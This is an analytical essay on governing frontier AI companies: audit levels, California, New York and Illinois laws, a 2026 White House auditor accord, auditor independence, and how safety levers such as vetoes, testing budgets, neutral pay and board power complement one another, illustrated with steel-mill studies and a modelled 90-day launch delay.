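In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 was achievable by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. METR's review of OpenAI was as short as a level 1 audit but had more access to code and staff than level 1 requires.

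Level 2 would greatly improve checks on compute shares and launch gates, because an auditor could compare what a policy requires with what managers did. But Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception. An executive who falsely reported that lawyers had approved an exemption might get past a level 2 auditor if nobody had written the conversation down.

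Audits also go out of date. A company can change a model's safeguards or a monitor's settings the day after an auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. A yearly check is enough for levers that change slowly, such as board seats and pay contracts, but compute allocation can change overnight, so it needs continuous records.

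### What the laws and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they govern their own compliance, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, which gives published commitments some legal force. However, the ban also gives lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer.

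Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Bad publicity and follow-up lawsuits probably deter a company of that size more than the fine does.

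Neither law requires an independent audit. Illinois was the first state to require one. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but large frontier developers will not need annual independent audits until 2028.

The White House accord of September 2026 moves faster but has no legal force. A headline in Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, captures its status. In early December the six signatories agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, list them:

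| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Outsiders can see whether each company has named an auditor by the end of the year. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor has done anything because, as Stan points out, the companies set no date for finishing the work. The board review is only an aim, and at Meta the founder's votes decide who sits on the board that would carry it out.

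The accord could still strengthen some levers. A committee that has to review compliance every year would have a reason to ask for records of launches and incidents, and an auditor's report would give directors information that executives had not written. But the dated commitments don't require the auditor to check compute shares, pay or vetoes, so a company could meet every deadline with an audit of technical controls alone.

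### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules for handling conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and reviews controls it helped to design. The gap she describes is real, although her firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms.

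In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may hope to be hired again. The best test of how this affects honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, had other technicians repeat some of the measurements, and later based part of the auditors' pay on accuracy.

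Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. It is also easier to check a pollution reading by measuring again than to check the quality of a launch decision. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to the terms they work under, and that companies behave better when they expect an honest report.

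AI evaluators already have ties to the companies they assess. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers limited the independence of some external testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire joined its pilot, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Developers can also shape an assessment without paying for it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw attackers could use, but not for a finding that an executive ignored a reviewer.

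Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board set up after the Enron scandal oversees the auditors of company accounts. They also suggest exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

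The six signatories could copy the main features of the Gujarat experiment by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. The shortage of qualified people would be a problem, since a few small organisations do most of this work and several of their staff used to work for developers. Because the first deadline is December 31, each company will probably pick and pay its own auditor, at least at first.

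## How the levers depend on one another

Much of a lever's value depends on which other levers the company has. For example, an auditor can tell a board that managers skipped a safety review, but this improves safety only if the directors have the power to act and the company can afford to carry out their decision.

### When two levers are complements

Two levers are complements when adopting both lowers risk by more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Suppose an invented developer has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident over the next few years. A launch veto alone would lower this by 2 percentage points, and so would a protected testing budget alone. Together they would lower it by 9:

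| | No testing budget | Testing budget |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 20% | 18% |
| Veto | 18% | 11% |

Five of the nine points come from combining the two levers, so they cannot be attributed to either one alone. The budget adds 7 points at a company that already has the veto, but only 2 at a company that does not. Anyone who tested each lever separately would conclude that neither helped much.

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give a general condition. They wanted to explain why companies elsewhere had often failed when they copied single features of Japanese business. Let x and y be any two packages of measures, and let f be the benefit of a package. The package x ∨ y contains everything in either, and x ∧ y contains only what is in both. The measures are complements if, for every x and y,

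f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

In the example, x is the veto, y is the budget, x ∧ y is neither lever and x ∨ y is both, so the condition becomes 2 − 0 ≤ 9 − 2. Because the condition allows equality, it also covers measures whose effects just add up, which the definition above excludes.

Complementarity works in both directions, so if the budget makes the veto more valuable, the veto makes the budget more valuable by the same amount. To check a larger set of measures, we can test one pair at a time while holding the others fixed. Five levers that a company either has or lacks form ten pairs, and testing each pair under the eight combinations of the other three takes 80 comparisons. There are too few frontier developers to make these comparisons with real data.

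Milgrom and Roberts also show that two changes can be harmful if made separately but beneficial if made together. For example, a developer might give its safety team a veto before paying for any tests. The team would have to guess which models were dangerous, and would block some harmless ones. Executives might then abolish the veto, and the next safety team would find it harder to get one.

### What happened in the steel mills

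The best-known evidence on complementary work practices comes from steelmaking. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) studied 36 American production lines at 17 companies. All the lines did the same job, unrolling coils of steel, treating them and rolling them up again, which made it easier to trace differences in output to differences in management.

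The researchers visited the lines, interviewed managers, workers and union representatives, and collected 2,190 monthly records. Their main measure was uptime, the share of scheduled time that a line was running. Traditional lines had narrow jobs, strict work rules, hourly pay and close supervision. The newer practices included incentive pay, problem-solving teams, flexible jobs, job security and training.

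Ichniowski and Shaw (1995), in *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, describe four groups of lines and give early estimates of how much better the newer practices worked. Shaw (2004), in *The Human Resources Revolution*, gives the figures from the 1997 article:

| Work practices | Lines in 1992 | Gain in uptime, early estimate | Gain in productivity, 1997 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 6 | Baseline | Baseline |
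| Better communication, limited teamwork | 15 | 2.4 points | 1.4% |
| Many new practices, including extensive teamwork | 11 | 3.6 points | 3.2% |
| Full set | 4 | 6.2 points | 6.7% |

In the early estimates, traditional lines ran for about 88% of their scheduled time and lines with the full set of practices ran for about 94%, so the lines with the full set were stopped for roughly half as long. Using one line's cost data, Ichniowski and Shaw valued the difference at about $173,000 a month. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995), the working paper behind the 1997 article, found that adopting one new practice by itself had no effect on productivity.

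Workers may keep useful ideas to themselves if a more efficient production line could cost them or a colleague a job. Teams that collect ideas therefore work better where workers have job security. Similarly, an AI company's channel for reporting dangers will receive few reports if engineers expect to be fired for using it.

An important weakness of the study is that no line switched to the full set while the researchers were watching, so the largest gains come from comparing different lines. Lines that moved to the two intermediate groups did improve, with the same workers and equipment. But *Insider Econometrics* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 2009) explains that companies do not choose their practices at random, and those that adopt a practice may be the ones with the most to gain from it. A developer that adopts a set of safety levers only because a regulator requires it might therefore benefit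 less.

Lines with the full set of practices would have done best even if the effects of the practices had simply added up. The main evidence for complementarity is that single practices had so little effect. In the 1997 figures, each step up the table also brings a larger gain than the one before (1.4, 1.8 and 3.5), but the early estimates do not show this pattern (2.4, 1.2 and 2.6).

Research on other organisations is mixed. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, reviewed 73 studies. Of the 44 that examined how particular elements work together, 19 found that all were complements, five found that none were, and the rest had mixed results. Of the 29 that examined whole systems, about four in five had clearly positive results. Ennen and Richter think complementarity may emerge only when enough elements are in place. The whole-system results may also reflect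 the separate benefits of many good practices rather than complementarity. The review suggests that combining different kinds of resources works better than adding more of the same kind.

The steel study applies only partly to safety. A mill manager sees uptime every month and wants more of it, whereas an AI executive may never see the accident that a lever prevented and may dislike the delay it caused. The study of risk officers at American banks is closer to the subject, but it combines the officers' rank, pay and committee meetings into a single score, so it cannot show whether each depended on the others to work. The evidence supports moderate confidence that isolated reforms often disappoint, but it doesn't show how much a particular pair of safety levers would reduce risk.

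### Four pairs that need each other

The case for pairing particular levers at AI companies rests mostly on how the levers work. Preventing a dangerous launch takes several steps, from noticing the danger to stopping the launch, and the launch goes ahead if any step fails. Levers that strengthen different steps therefore multiply each other's effect.

**A veto and money for independent testing.** A reviewer with a veto but no tests of their own must rely on the launch team's results. They can approve a model or block it on a hunch, but they will not be able to block models that way often. Tests without a veto may still help, because engineers can fix the problems the tests reveal, but executives can ignore results they dislike. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had both evaluations that showed a problem and someone willing to act on them.

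The testing money must also be available at the right time. A reviewer who asks for another month of tests will need extra chips and staff just when the product team wants them most. If the reviewer has to ask the product team's boss for them, that boss can defeat the veto without overriding it, by refusing the request.

**A veto and pay that does not punish delay.** Suppose a reviewer whose shares would lose value objects to 30% of the dangerous launches they know about, while a reviewer on neutral pay objects to 60%. If reviewers can only advise, executives accept 30% of their objections. If reviewers have a veto, 90% of their objections hold. The company then stops these shares of the dangerous launches that its reviewer knows about:

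| | Advice only | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer loses money from a delay | 9% | 27% |
| Reviewer's pay is neutral | 18% | 54% |

With these invented numbers, the veto alone adds 18 percentage points and neutral pay alone adds 9, but together they add 45. A company that gave its reviewers a veto but left them holding valuable shares would get less than half of the combined gain.

The incentives of the people who supply the evidence matter too. If the engineers on a launch team receive a bonus for launching on time, even a well-paid reviewer who is not afraid to object may never hear about a failed test.

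**Board power, information and staff support.** Directors who can dismiss the chief executive will rarely know when to do so if they learn about safety only from that executive. Well-informed directors without real power can only complain or resign, which is roughly the position of an outside director at Meta. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last against staff opposition.

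No charter can guarantee staff support, but a board can make it more likely by regularly showing employees safety results and the reasons for its decisions. Employees can then judge an unpopular decision on its merits. If they first hear of a dispute on the day the board dismisses the chief executive, most will probably side with the person they know.

A safety research team that is separate from the product teams needs a channel back to them. Without one, the team can discover and report a serious flaw, but product managers may never read the report. If there is a channel but no separation, product managers can use it to pressure the researchers. The company needs a rule that makes the researchers' findings part of the launch decision, such as requiring the product team to answer each serious finding in writing before release.

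Steelmaking offers some evidence on such channels. Shaw reports that workers on lines with the newer practices communicated with most of the other workers on their line, including those on other shifts, while workers on traditional lines communicated with far fewer. The newer lines also gave workers time together, training and a financial reason to solve problems, rather than relying on a suggestion box.

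### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma proposes that boards test whether a company has the authority to pause, the money to sustain the delay and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. His suggestion that the finance chief model a 90-day delay shows how these three levers fit together.

Take an invented developer that is about to launch a model when its reviewers ask for 90 more days. Compared with launching on time, the delay would change its cash like this:

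| Item | Effect over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Lost sales of the new model | −$1,500 million |
| Existing customers who leave for a rival | −$400 million |
| Refunds for missed delivery dates | −$150 million |
| Extra testing | −$50 million |
| Savings from using the idle chips for other work | +$300 million |
| **Total** | **−$1,800 million** |

The bill for the chips reserved for the new model is not in the table because the company pays it either way.

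The company has $6 billion in cash. It expects to spend $2 billion more than it earns over these 90 days even if it launches on time, which would leave $4 billion. The full delay would reduce that to $2.2 billion, and its lenders can demand early repayment if its cash falls below $3 billion. If the delay's cost builds up evenly, at $20 million a day, the company can afford to wait only 50 days.

The reviewers' veto has no time limit on paper, but in practice it lasts 50 days. If they ask for 90 days, the finance chief can truthfully reply that the delay would put the company in breach of its loans. Dropping fixed delivery dates from customer contracts would avoid the refunds and add four or five days. A $1 billion standby loan, arranged in advance, would extend the limit to 100 days, as long as the lender could not refuse to pay out because the launch was late. Keeping that loan available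 would cost $5 million a year, assuming a 0.5% annual fee.

Authority and money are still not enough if executives can ignore the veto without penalty. If the chief executive releases the model on day 10, the company avoids $1.6 billion of the cost. A fine on the company is unlikely to outweigh that, so the penalty has to fall on the executives' own pay or jobs. Sharma also wants any bypass to be reported promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct what went wrong.

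If a company lacked the money to pause, executives facing strict penalties for bypassing a veto could obey it only by defaulting on the company's loans, so the board would probably grant an override. If nobody had the authority to pause, executives would have no decision to bypass.

The largest developers, such as Anthropic, may have enough cash for a delay like this, so the pressure on them would come more from the share price, the value of employees' equity and falling behind rivals. Sharma therefore wants the finance chief to estimate the effect on pay and on the company's forecasts to investors as well as on cash. He treats 90 days as a stress test, and some safety problems could take longer to fix.

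### When levers get in each other's way

Levers can also be substitutes, meaning that together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. This usually happens when they do the same job. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of dangerous models, together they catch 84%. The second reviewer adds only 24 percentage points, though that may still be worth the cost.

But a second reviewer can make the first less careful. If each assumes that the other will find the problems and now catches only 35% of them, together they catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer working alone. In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security if each relies on the others, or if managers feel safe enough to take more risk. A developer can limit the problem by having reviewers record their judgments before seeing anyone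 else's, and by naming one person who answers for the final decision.

Pay tied to risk can complement a veto or partly replace it, depending on whose pay changes. Neutral pay for the reviewer makes a veto more valuable because the reviewer is more willing to use it. A chief executive who stood to lose a fortune from a dangerous launch would propose fewer such launches, so the reviewer would have fewer to stop. But no realistic penalty is large enough to make a veto unnecessary for the rare catastrophes that matter most.

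False assurance is harder to detect than a missing lever. Suppose managers used to let ten dangerous models through each year, but become less careful once the company sets up a safety committee and now send it 13. If the committee stops a fifth of them, 10.4 a year are still released, slightly more than before. Outsiders would see the committee block two or three launches a year and conclude that it was working. To notice the problem, the directors would have to track how many serious problems reach the committee as well as how many it stops.

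### What to adopt first

A reform is worth making alone if it does some good and no harm without the others. Independent testing meets this standard well because engineers can fix many of the flaws it finds without anyone using a veto, and a later board, regulator or court can still use the results. Neutral pay for safety reviewers is also safe to introduce alone, though it achieves less while they can only advise.

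A veto without tests is riskier, because people will read the reviewer's silence as approval. New directors without their own source of information may provide little more than reassurance, and separating a safety team with no route back into product decisions could leave the company less informed than before. A company that cannot do everything at once could reasonably proceed in this order:

1. Fund independent tests, and send the results to the board as well as to executives.
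2. Make the reviewers' pay neutral, and protect them and their sources from dismissal.
3. Give the reviewers a veto, with written overrides and enough money to sustain a delay.
4. Make executives' deferred pay depend on respecting the veto.
5. Write the main powers into a charter or legal agreement that executives cannot change alone.

Some evidence from the steel industry favors introducing the supporting practice first. Shaw describes a second study, of 34 production lines at smaller mills, in which companies introduced problem-solving teams only where they already had incentive pay. The teams then made the incentive pay more effective.

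The main objection to going step by step is that the company may never finish. Milgrom and Roberts warn that performance can get worse midway through a change. Managers may then abandon it. In a later passage, quoted in Klein's *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012), they argue that coordinating the general direction of a change from the centre can keep most of its benefits and make it much easier to carry out. A board could do this by approving all five steps at the start, with a date for each.

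Opportunities for change do not always come in a convenient order either. Ichniowski and Shaw found that the newest steel lines were the most likely to have the newer practices. Older lines tended to change when they faced closure, often under new managers. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was a similar opportunity, because the company wanted something from California's attorney general and accepted legally binding powers for its safety committee in return. Reformers who get such a chance should take the fifth step first, even if the tests are not ready, because the chance may not come again. They should then treat the missing tests as urgent.

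The White House accord puts information before power by setting its deadline for hiring auditors a month before its target date for a board committee's review. This order is sensible if both steps happen, but if the committee is never formed, the auditors may report mainly to the executives whose decisions they are supposed to check.
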